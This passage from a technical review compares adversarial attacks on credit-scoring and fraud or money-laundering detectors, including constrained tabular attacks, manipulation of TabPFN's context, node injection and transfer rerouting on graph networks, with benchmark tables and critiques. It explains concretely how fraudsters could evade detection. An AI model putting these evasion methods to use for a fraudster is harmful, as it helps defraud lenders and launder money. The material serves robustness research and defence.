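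With the usual ten steps, the checkpoints come after steps 3 and 5 and then after every later step. An earlier paper on the attack, *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), reports that CAPGD returns the best record it found, whereas CPGD returns the last one even if an earlier one was better.

The repair step covers only equations. CAPGD still relies on the penalty for other rules, such as the one on open accounts, so it can return invalid records. This is probably why *FraudBench*, which also uses CAPGD, found many invalid loans until it froze some of the features.

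### MOEVA and CAA: adding a genetic search

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's scores, so it also works on tree ensembles. It keeps a population of altered versions of one record. In each generation, it creates new versions by mixing the features of existing ones and making random changes. It then evaluates each version on three quantities it tries to minimize: the model's score for the correct class, the distance from the original record, and the total penalty for broken rules.

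The search keeps the objectives separate instead of adding them up. If one version of a loan fools the model but breaks a rule, and another is valid but doesn't fool the model, neither is better on every objective. The search can therefore keep both, and combining them later may produce a version that is valid and fools the model.

In the benchmark described below, MOEVA creates 100 new versions of each loan application in each of 100 generations and keeps a population of 200. This requires about 10,000 scores per loan. A lender testing its own model can easily compute that many, but an applicant could not obtain them by submitting applications.

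CAA runs CAPGD first, then runs MOEVA on the records where CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues found that CAPGD was 75 times faster than MOEVA, and that CAA was up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. MOEVA is sometimes necessary, though. On botnet traffic with 360 rules, CAPGD did not fool TabNet on any record, while CAA fooled it on every record that TabNet had classified correctly.

### TabularBench on Lending Club loans

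In *Tabular Bench*, the same researchers (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used CAA to benchmark more than 200 models on credit, phishing, botnet, malware and intensive-care data. The credit data contain 1.22 million Lending Club loans, of which 20% ended in default. The attacks could not change 19 features that the lender controls. They could move the scaled features by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5, which is enough to change one feature by 0.5 or 25 features by 0.1 each.

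The five architectures are TabTransformer, TabNet and the three feedforward networks from the transfer experiments on loan data: RLN, VIME and STG. The table gives the percentage of defaults each model caught. The CPGD and CAPGD columns come from *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, which reports the same clean results.

| Model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | CAA | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, CAA |
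|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |

A lender that tested these models only with CPGD would have concluded that all five were completely robust. The choice of attack also affects how the architectures compare. TabTransformer is much more robust than RLN under CAPGD, but most of that difference disappears when MOEVA is run on the remaining loans.

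Before the models were trained on adversarial examples, only STG held up well. Its gates may have switched off some of the features a borrower can change. The five models ranked ordinary loans almost equally well, with AUROCs between 0.709 and 0.722 (XGBoost's was 0.723), so a lender could not have spotted STG's robustness from its performance on those loans.

The unconstrained attack, which ignored the rules, left every undefended model's result at its clean value because the benchmark counts an invalid record as a failed attack. These results therefore don't show robustness. RLN, for example, caught 68.3% of defaults under the unconstrained attack and none under CAA. The same problem made *FraudBench*'s filtered scores uninformative.

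These percentages are recall on defaults, although the benchmark calls them accuracy, and recall alone can be misleading. After adversarial training, TabNet approved every loan and caught no defaults. With synthetic loans from a generator called GOGGLE added to the training, it rejected every loan, so it scored 100% with and without an attack.

Less extreme versions of this problem are harder to notice. Adding synthetic loans from another generator, CTGAN, raised the adversarially trained TabTransformer's recall under attack from 70.3% to 78.5%. We calculate from the reported accuracy and recall that the share of good payers it wrongly flagged also rose, from about 45% to 54%. A model that flags more loans usually catches more defaults, whether or not anyone attacks it.

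This also weakens one of the benchmark's main findings. Simonetto and colleagues report that clean and robust accuracy on the credit data are closely correlated after adversarial training, at 0.76, compared with 0.15 after ordinary training. Both accuracies are measured as recall, so differences in how many loans the models flag could produce much of that correlation.

RLN's improvement looks more genuine. Adversarial training raised its recall under attack from zero to 63.0%, while the share of good payers it wrongly flagged rose only from about 37% to 39%.

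### Small changes and the DeepFool attack

CAA searches for any adversarial example within its budget. DeepFool has no budget and searches for the smallest change that moves the record across the model's decision boundary. It treats the model as linear near the record, steps to where the boundary would then be, and repeats until the prediction changes.

If the model is linear, DeepFool reaches the decision boundary in one step. The logistic model in the first section has weights of 1.2 and −0.8 and gave a fraudulent payment z = 0.44. DeepFool's step is −z/(1.2² + 0.8²) times the weights, or (−0.254, 0.169), which brings z to zero. In practice, the attack goes slightly further to make sure it crosses the boundary.

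In *TabAttackBench*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) compare five white-box attacks, covering both kinds, on four models and eleven datasets. They argue that researchers should report the size and character of the changes as well as the success rate. Their benchmark therefore measures how far an attack moves a record, how many features it changes, how much it changes features that normally vary little, and how unusual the altered record is compared with real ones.

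These measures help distinguish a model that fails after a tiny change from one that fails only after an implausible change. They are less useful for judging whether a fraud would go unnoticed, because investigators see only the payments that the detector flags.

### The peer-to-peer lending grid

Niewzwaag and colleagues tested DeepFool alongside FGSM, PGD and random noise on the Lending Club loans described in the first section. They compared a logistic regression, a feedforward network and a model they call FT-Transformer. (Its listed sequence length is 4, so it may not give each column its own token, as the standard version does.)

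They trained six versions of each model: one on clean data alone, four on clean data with one-fifth adversarial examples from a single attack, and one on clean data with a mixture of all four attacks. The gradient-based attacks could change only income, the debt-to-income ratio, and two measures of revolving credit. Salt-and-pepper noise set some of these values to their minimum or maximum and could also swap the loan's purpose or the borrower's zip code.

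The table gives the ROC AUC for the logistic regression, the feedforward network and the transformer, in that order. It leaves out the PGD results because they are all within 0.005 of the FGSM results.

| Training | Clean test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.904, 0.901, 0.905 | 0.862, 0.873, 0.868 | 0.870, 0.878, 0.856 | 0.861, 0.855, 0.864 |
| FGSM | 0.898, 0.897, 0.901 | 0.947, 0.952, 0.980 | 0.909, 0.891, 0.894 | 0.855, 0.852, 0.858 |
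| PGD | 0.898, 0.895, 0.902 | 0.948, 0.954, 0.976 | 0.910, 0.895, 0.911 | 0.855, 0.854, 0.861 |
| DeepFool | 0.901, 0.900, 0.903 | 0.918, 0.888, 0.894 | 0.904, 0.901, 0.907 | 0.858, 0.853, 0.864 |
| Noise | 0.903, 0.898, 0.904 | 0.864, 0.863, 0.864 | 0.861, 0.872, 0.853 | 0.863, 0.873, 0.879 |
| Mixed | 0.900, 0.899, 0.903 | 0.929, 0.912, 0.979 | 0.906, 0.898, 0.917 | 0.858, 0.867, 0.875 |

They then repeated the experiment on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another US peer-to-peer lender, where the noise could change the borrower's state instead of the zip code.

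| Training | Clean test | FGSM test | DeepFool test | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.702, 0.698, 0.711 | 0.666, 0.588, 0.643 | 0.635, 0.545, 0.638 | 0.700, 0.690, 0.708 |
| FGSM | 0.695, 0.705, 0.699 | 0.701, 0.811, 0.712 | 0.706, 0.767, 0.706 | 0.693, 0.697, 0.696 |
| PGD | 0.694, 0.703, 0.699 | 0.695, 0.827, 0.715 | 0.693, 0.766, 0.707 | 0.692, 0.695, 0.696 |
| DeepFool | 0.685, 0.697, 0.705 | 0.712, 0.728, 0.708 | 0.724, 0.756, 0.712 | 0.684, 0.690, 0.703 |
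| Noise | 0.702, 0.709, 0.709 | 0.660, 0.589, 0.632 | 0.620, 0.539, 0.617 | 0.701, 0.701, 0.706 |
| Mixed | 0.689, 0.699, 0.701 | 0.692, 0.761, 0.704 | 0.693, 0.759, 0.699 | 0.687, 0.691, 0.698 |

Among the models trained on clean data, the feedforward network was the most fragile on Prosper, where DeepFool lowered its AUC from 0.698 to 0.545. On Lending Club, it did slightly better than the other two models under both FGSM and DeepFool. The ranking of the architectures therefore differs between the two datasets.

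Even the Lending Club comparison is unstable. In the main results, the transformer caught 50.5% of defaults under DeepFool and the network caught 75.1%, but the paper's appendix reports 60.2% and 64.4% for the same tests, also averaged over five folds.

The models' clean AUC of about 0.90 on Lending Club is also suspicious. No model in TabularBench scored above 0.723 on loans from the same lender, and the Prosper models reached only about 0.70. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data include features that reveal the outcome. The zip code may be one of them, since random noise lowered the AUC by about 0.04 on Lending Club, where it could swap the zip code, but by less than 0.01 on Prosper, where it could not.

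If the zip code does reveal the outcome, the modest damage from the gradient-based attacks on Lending Club is weak evidence of robustness, because those attacks could not change the most useful column. The larger losses on Prosper would then better indicate how a credit model behaves when applicants misstate their finances.

### When the alteration gives away the answer

Most of the adversarially trained models had a higher AUC on attacked loans than on clean ones, like the PGD-trained network in the first section. On Prosper, the FGSM-trained network had an AUC of 0.811 on FGSM examples and 0.705 on clean data.

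The attack used the true labels and altered only defaulters. We can tell because the logistic regression trained on clean data approved exactly the same share of good payers, 83.9%, on the clean, FGSM, PGD and DeepFool test sets. Any sign of alteration in these tests therefore proved that the borrower had defaulted, which researchers call label leaking.

The changes were also large enough to be noticeable. Features were scaled from 0 to 1, and FGSM could move each one by 0.1. Reported incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million, and a tenth of that range is about $870,000. Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling, but even if this had capped incomes at $1 million, the attack could have added $100,000 to incomes that average about $74,000. A model trained on such examples could learn to predict default when an unusually high income is combined with otherwise weak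 finances.

That rule would fail against a defaulter who exaggerated by 10,000 dollars. It would also penalize good payers who exaggerated, and a lender can't assume that only future defaulters exaggerate. A better test would apply similar changes to some good payers.

The Prosper results don't support Niewzwaag and colleagues' view that the gains from DeepFool training come from a stronger decision boundary rather than from a clue of this kind. The DeepFool-trained network had an AUC of 0.756 on DeepFool examples and 0.697 on clean ones, and a stronger boundary alone would not make disguised defaulters easier to rank than undisguised ones.

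The paper doesn't specify which model the test examples were built on. As the first section explained, the logistic regression's improvement under attack rules out a fresh attack on the trained model. FGSM and PGD gave identical results for the logistic regressions after every kind of training, as expected if the examples were built on a linear model, whose gradient never changes direction. For the networks, the two attacks gave slightly different results every time. The researchers therefore probably built one set of examples for each type of model, using the version trained on clean data.

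On that reading, the first row of each table shows direct white-box attacks. The FGSM and DeepFool results in the other rows show transfer attacks from an undefended model to a hardened model of the same type, so they don't measure how well the hardened model resists attacks crafted against it.

Training on one attack gave little protection against a very different one. FGSM-trained models did no better against noise than models trained on clean data, and noise-trained models gained almost nothing against FGSM. Mixed training gave more even protection, which is useful to a lender that doesn't know which attack to expect, but the same leak affects its gains against the gradient-based attacks.

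### TabPFN: predicting from examples in context

TabPFN is a transformer that a lender can use without further training, because its developers have already trained it on a huge number of synthetic tables. To make a prediction, the lender gives it a set of labelled records, called the context, along with the new record. The model uses attention to compare the new record with the labelled ones and predicts its label in one pass.

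As a much simplified example, suppose the context contains a fraudulent payment of 800 dollars and a legitimate one of 400, and each gets a weight of e⁻ᵈ, where d is its distance from the new payment in hundreds of dollars. For a new payment of 700 dollars, the weights are 0.368 and 0.050, so the fraud score is 0.368/0.418 = 0.88. If the fraudster lowers the payment to 550 dollars, the weights become 0.082 and 0.223, and the score falls to 0.27.

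The fraudster can also lower the score by changing the context. If the fraudster keeps the payment at 700 dollars but gets one legitimate payment of 700 dollars into the context, that record has a weight of 1 and the score falls to 0.26. This is closer to poisoning than to evasion, but it takes effect as soon as the context changes, without retraining. A bank that regularly refreshed the context with recent payments would need to control which ones it added.

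Djilani and colleagues tested only the first route. They assumed the attacker knew the model's weights and context but could not alter either. Under CAA, the second version of TabPFN caught 8.5% of defaults on Lending Club loans, and TabICL, a similar model, caught 10.2%. Both did about as badly as the undefended TabTransformer and far worse than STG, which caught 52.6% in the same study.

The researchers ran both models with one prediction pass instead of averaging the default four. This made no significant difference to clean accuracy, but averaging could still affect robustness. The context held only 10,000 loans, about 1% of the number available for training the other models.

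They also cite work on the second route, in which changing a single context example could make a simple linear transformer give any prediction the attacker wanted. Those attacks did not readily carry over to GPT-2, a larger language model, but gradient-based attacks on its context succeeded. Neither model is TabPFN, so these results show that the risk is plausible but do not measure it for a fraud detector.

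TabPFN needs no training, so an attacker with some labelled data can also easily use it as a surrogate. Djilani and colleagues report that adversarial examples built on tabular foundation models, the class that includes TabPFN, transferred to random forests and XGBoost, and to a lesser extent to other deep models. Some of these attacks were stronger than those built on conventional surrogates.

Changing the context can also defend the model. Adversarial in-context learning gradually replaces context records with adversarial examples that keep their correct labels. On Lending Club, this raised the share of defaults caught under attack from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing any weights, and it worked better than adversarial fine-tuning. As in TabularBench, recall doesn't measure how many more good payers the model would reject.

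### Architecture or training?

TabularBench allows the best comparison because it trained every architecture in the same ways. The next table shows the percentage of defaults caught under CAA by models trained on real loans plus synthetic ones from a generator called TVAE. The last column gives the approximate percentage of good payers that the adversarially trained model wrongly flagged, calculated from its accuracy and recall.

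| Model | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Good payers flagged after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 4.8 | 66.5 | 40 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 64.3 | 38 |
| VIME | 0.7 | 66.1 | 39 |
| STG | 50.5 | 67.8 | 39 |
| TabNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |

The first four models range from 0% to 50.5% with ordinary training, but are within four percentage points of one another with adversarial training. The adversarially trained versions don't flag many more good payers than the originals did. For these four, the training method matters far more than whether the model uses attention. TabNet is the exception, since it approved almost every loan after both kinds of training.

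Adversarial training was less reliable without the synthetic loans. It helped TabTransformer and RLN a lot but barely helped VIME, and it made STG approve nearly every loan. A lender would therefore need to test the specific combination of model, data and training it planned to use.

Architecture still mattered on the phishing data. After adversarial training without synthetic data, TabTransformer caught 56.7% of attacked phishing addresses, while STG caught 90.0%. STG also wrongly flagged about 22% of legitimate addresses, compared with 8% for TabTransformer, so a stricter threshold explains at least part of its lead.

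## Do the attacks work on graph neural networks that detect fraud?

A graph neural network scores an account partly by the accounts it deals with, so a fraudster can lower the score without changing anything in the account's own record. Attacks that exploit this have worked on several published detectors, but the damage ranges from slight to almost total. The damage depends heavily on which links between accounts the attacker can change and how many links the fraudulent account already had.

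### How neighbours change a score

Take a network with one feature per account, standardised so that 0 is average and higher values are riskier. It computes

score = 0.5 × own feature + 0.5 × average of the neighbours' features

and the bank flags scores of 0.7 or more. An account with a feature of 1.0 and two neighbours at 1.2 and 0.8 scores 1.0. Suppose the fraudster links it to a harmless-looking account at −1.0. The neighbours' average falls to (1.2 + 0.8 − 1.0)/3 = 0.33, the score falls to 0.67, and the account passes, although its own feature is still 1.0.

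The same link has a different effect on other accounts. If an account has no neighbours, the network uses 0 as their average.

| Neighbours before the attack | Own feature | Neighbours' average | Score | Score after adding one neighbour at −1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 (flagged) |
| Two | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.67 (passes) |
| None | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 (passes) |

Real networks use many features and repeat the averaging in several layers with learned weights. With two layers, an account's score also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

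An attacker can alter features, as in the earlier sections, or add, remove or reroute edges, the links between nodes. In a node-injection attack, the attacker creates new nodes, such as newly opened accounts, and chooses their features and links. Choi, Kim and Whang (2025), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, argue that injecting nodes is more feasible than changing existing links, which takes privileged access. Changing other people's links does take such access, but a money launderer can choose where to send their own transfers without it.

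### Choosing links with a gradient

FGSM makes small changes to inputs, such as adding 0.1 to a feature, but a transfer can't be changed slightly because it either happens or doesn't. Trying every combination of changes is also impractical. In one of the money-laundering tests below, the attacker could redirect any of 1,611 transfers to any of about 6,355 other accounts, which gives about 10 million ways to redirect one transfer and about 50 trillion ways to redirect two.

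One solution is to treat links as if they could be fractional. If the new link in the example has a weight w between 0 and 1, the neighbours' average is (2 − w)/(2 + w). Its derivative at w = 0 is −1, so the gradient correctly shows that the link would lower the score. However, extrapolating from that gradient gives a score of 0.5 with the full link, when the true score is 0.67, so the attacker has to rescore the graph with whole links before relying on the result. Gradient attacks therefore carry over from feedforward networks to differentiable graph models, but they need an extra step to convert fractional links into real ones.

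Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, use this approach to reroute transfers. They give each transfer a probability p of changing its recipient and a probability distribution over possible new recipients. If p is 0.4 and the distribution puts 0.75 on account C and 0.25 on account D, then in the relaxed graph 0.6 of the transfer goes to the original recipient, 0.3 to C and 0.1 to D. The attack adjusts these probabilities using gradients and keeps the sum of the p values within the budget. It then uses the probabilities to randomly sample several graphs in which each transfer goes to a single recipient, and keeps the graph that worsens the detector's performance most.

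Other attacks use a trained model to make the choice. Ju, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks*, treat injection as a series of decisions and train the attacker by reinforcement learning, without access to the target's internals. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) first describes an attack that is optimised separately for each target. One new node with one link was enough to make the network misclassify 100%, 98.60% and 94.98% of nodes in three public datasets. Because optimising for every target is slow, the paper also presents a trained generator, G-NIA, that produces attacks 500 times faster.

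### MonTi and fraud gangs

Choi and colleagues describe their study as the first to attack graph neural networks designed for fraud detection. Their attack, MonTi, simulates a gang trying to hide several frauds at once by adding new nodes around them. The gang knows the graph and some of the labels but can't access the detector, so it develops the attack using a surrogate model.

MonTi uses a transformer that takes in the frauds to hide, along with up to 128 nodes within two links of them and a random starting vector for each new node. Attention lets each new node's representation depend on all the others. MonTi uses these representations to generate the new nodes' features and score every possible link at the same time, whereas the earlier attacks generate features and links one after the other. Each new node gets at least one link to a fraud, and the remaining links go to the highest-scoring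 pairs, so some new nodes can have many more links than others. During training, MonTi adds random noise to the scores before it picks the links, and computes gradients as if the choice were smooth.

The three datasets cover fake news articles, fake Yelp reviews and fraudulent medical-insurance claims. Only the insurance data concern financial fraud, and none of the graphs contains payments. The detectors CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which neighbours to use, while GAGA averages neighbours in groups. The table gives the percentage of targeted frauds that each detector missed. The surrogate was a GCN, a simple general-purpose graph network, in every column except the last.

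| Data | Detector | No attack | Best earlier attack | MonTi | MonTi, surrogate of the detector's own type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | CARE-GNN | 48.0 | 60.7 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| Fake news | PC-GNN | 55.6 | 66.3 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Fake news | GAGA | 21.7 | 25.8 | 41.3 | 46.9 |
| Yelp reviews | CARE-GNN | 29.8 | 34.8 | 55.6 | 31.9 |
| Yelp reviews | PC-GNN | 59.1 | 63.6 | 94.2 | 69.9 |
| Yelp reviews | GAGA | 28.0 | 28.8 | 29.6 | 37.7 |
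| Insurance claims | CARE-GNN | 16.4 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 26.8 |
| Insurance claims | PC-GNN | 16.2 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 20.6 |
| Insurance claims | GAGA | 15.7 | 23.4 | 27.3 | 35.0 |

Attacks built on a GCN transfer to other graph networks, but the effect on insurance fraud was much smaller than on fake news. With the GCN surrogate, the MonTi attack raised the share of missed fraudulent claims by only 2 to 12 percentage points. Choi and colleagues point out that the insurance data have smaller gangs than the news data, and yes-or-no features that limit what a new claim can look like.

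On Yelp, attacks built on the GCN fooled CARE-GNN and PC-GNN much more often than attacks built on a separately trained copy of the target detector. This is surprising because the GCN was very poor at the task. Its AUC on these reviews was only 0.58, and it missed 87% of the targeted frauds before any attack. The surrogate's guidance may therefore matter less than the number of new reviews.

An experiment on the news data supports this for some detectors. Against CARE-GNN, MonTi raised the share of missed frauds from 48.0% to 88.8%. The share still reached 79.6% when the researchers chose the new links at random, and 78.2% when they copied the new nodes' features from random existing articles. Against GAGA, the full attack raised the share from 21.7% to 43.7%, but the version with random features raised it only to 25.7%. The experiment lacked a proper control in which both the features and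 the links were random.

The attack budgets were also large. On the Yelp data, the gang could add 25 reviews with 2,120 links to hide about five existing reviews on average. On the news data it could add 52 articles with 2,356 links to hide about 12, and on the insurance data 19 claims with 130 links to hide five or six. A Yelp review's links follow from its author, product, rating and date, so a real gang could not freely choose about 80 links per review. The results also cover only the frauds that the gang wanted to hide, so they don't show whether the detector would flag the new nodes.

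The smallest gangs in the news data could add only one article, but MonTi still raised CARE-GNN's misses from 48.0% to 58.7%. For the largest gangs, misses rose from 55.0% to 98.7%. Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat, but gangs with more neighbours could also add more articles, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of the extra articles.

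MonTi is also designed for graphs with only one type of link. A payment graph might link two transactions because they share a card, a merchant or a location, and these links differ in how much they reveal and how easily a fraudster can fake them. Choi and colleagues leave graphs with several types of link to future work.

### Rerouting laundered money

Heijmans and colleagues provide the most direct test on financial transactions. The task was to classify each transfer in simulated bank data from IBM, where about 0.1% of transfers in one dataset and 0.05% in another were laundering. Most transfers in these data are between accounts that have dealt with each other more than once. Earlier attacks use a graph that shows only whether two accounts are linked, so they can't reroute one of several transfers between the same pair. Heijmans and colleagues give every transfer its own column in the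 graph's matrix, so the attack can change each one separately.

The white-box attacker could change the recipient of an illicit transfer to another criminal account, but could not alter amounts, times or anyone else's transfers. On the main detector, Multi-GIN, rerouting up to 5% of illicit transfers lowered PR-AUC by less than 5%. Rerouting half of them, about 800 transfers in the dataset with more laundering, lowered it by up to a fifth. Random rerouting under the same rules lowered PR-AUC much less, so the gradient contributed to the attack's effect.

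Against a second detector, Multi-PNA, the attack did much better than random rerouting on only one of two datasets. When the attacker rerouted half of the illicit transfers, the detector's PR-AUC fell by about 24% on that dataset, compared with 4% for random rerouting, and by about 3% on the other, compared with 2%.

Even this restricted attacker is powerful, because it acts for every criminal account in the data (6,357 in the larger test), while real launderers work in separate groups. The paper also doesn't describe any check that accounts still receive enough money to cover their payments. If the attacker sends a transfer to account C instead of account B, B's later payments stay in the graph even though B never received the funds.

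The restrictions still matter a lot. When Heijmans and colleagues let the attacker reroute any transfer to any account, changing 10% of all transfers lowered PR-AUC by 39% to 70%. Random rerouting lowered it by 19% to 64%. Without restrictions, a gradient-based attack can therefore look very effective even when random changes to the graph would cause most of the damage.

Adversarial training worked well against the restricted attack. The researchers fine-tuned Multi-GIN on graphs with 20% of illicit transfers rerouted. Rerouting half of the illicit transfers then did only about as much damage as random rerouting had done to the original model. PR-AUC on unaltered data changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. However, the researchers tested the model against the same kind of attack they had trained it on, and they leave attacks that change amounts or add accounts to future work.

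A launderer might also want to avoid leaving visible traces. In a separate experiment on artificial graphs, the researchers penalised the attack for changing the number of two- and three-account loops, which are common laundering patterns. A small penalty greatly reduced these changes and weakened the attack by less than one percentage point of PR-AUC, so a bank that monitored only such loops could easily miss it.

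*AuditVotes* (2025) instead defends detectors by certifying that no change to a fixed number of an account's transactions can flip the prediction for that account. The method raised both ordinary and certified accuracy on T-Finance, a real transaction network, and on simulated laundering data. A certificate holds against any attack within its limit, including attacks not yet invented. However, fraud is rare in the data, so a detector that approved every account would also score highly on both measures.

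### When one link is a large change

A budget of 0.1 standard deviations limits how far each input to a feedforward network can move, but the effect of a one-link budget on a graph network depends on how many neighbours the account already has. In the first table, the same new neighbour moved the neighbours' average by 0.18 for the account with ten neighbours and by 1.0 for the account with none.

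Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim (2026) show how serious this can be in *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* They assign a weight to adding or deleting each type of link and limit the total weight of the changes for each fraud. One of their financial datasets contains simulated card transactions, linked by a shared card, merchant, location or type. The other contains listed companies, some of which committed accounting fraud, linked by investment, supplier and customer ties. The table gives the AUC when identity-like links, such as a shared card, have low weights and the limit is 2 units. The researchers altered only frauds and used the lowest score that any of several attacks achieved for each one.

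| Model | Uses links | Cards, clean | Cards, attacked | Companies, clean | Companies, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | No | 0.788 | 0.788 | 0.715 | 0.715 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.789 | 0.789 |
| R-GCN | Yes | 0.878 | 0.325 | 0.631 | 0.003 |
| R-GCN, adversarially trained | Yes | 0.853 | 0.686 | 0.644 | 0.229 |
| CARE-GNN | Yes | 0.701 | 0.654 | 0.697 | 0.026 |
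| Boosted trees with neighbour data | Yes | 0.869 | 0.551 | 0.785 | 0.473 |

On the company data, R-GCN, a graph network with separate weights for each type of link, ranked almost every attacked fraudulent company as less suspicious than almost every honest one. This happened because 70% to 91% of the fraudulent companies had no neighbours of a given type, so one new link supplied all of that part of the network's input. Trees that used neighbour data also did worse under attack, so the weakness comes from relying on links and not only from the graph network's design.

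The feedforward network and the ordinary trees kept their scores because the attacker could change only links, which these models don't use. This doesn't show that they are robust, since a fraudster who could also edit features might evade them. The prices are also hypothetical, so the figures don't show how easily anyone could fool a real detector.

Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim propose a simple defence, a gate that ignores a node's links of a given type unless the node has a minimum number of them. If the network in the first example required two neighbours, adding one to the isolated account would leave its score at 0.75, and the bank would still flag it. A fraudster who added two would meet the minimum and lower the score to 0.25. In the experiments, gating did better than both reweighting the links and dropping them for only 2 of the 17 link types tested. One of these was in the card data,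 where the gain under attack was up to 0.061 AUC.

They also tested a procedure that chooses between using some links and ignoring the graph altogether. It ignored the graph 82% of the time, and they recommend doing so when a bank doesn't know how hard links are to fake. But on unattacked card data, R-GCN's AUC was 0.09 higher than the feedforward network's. A bank that ignored the graph would lose that advantage every day to guard against an attack that might be rare.

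Results on product reviews are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on payments, because the links between reviews have little in common with transfers of money. Results can differ greatly even between two review sites. Under the same scenario, R-GCN's AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.043 on Yelp but only from 0.976 to 0.739 on Amazon.

### Feedforward networks as surrogates

A feedforward network that takes only an account's own features as input can't guide an edge attack, because its loss has no derivative with respect to an edge. An attacker could use it to choose a change to the account's features, then try that change on a graph network. In the example above, the account's own feature has half the weight, so lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 would cut the score only from 1.0 to 0.75, and the bank would still flag the account. None of these studies tests such a transfer.

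A feedforward network that also receives summaries of an account's neighbours would be a better surrogate. The attacker could use its gradient to learn that lowering the neighbours' average risk would help, then look for new links that lower it. The boosted trees with neighbour data were vulnerable to new links for the same reason, but no one has tested whether links chosen to fool such a feedforward network would also fool a graph network.
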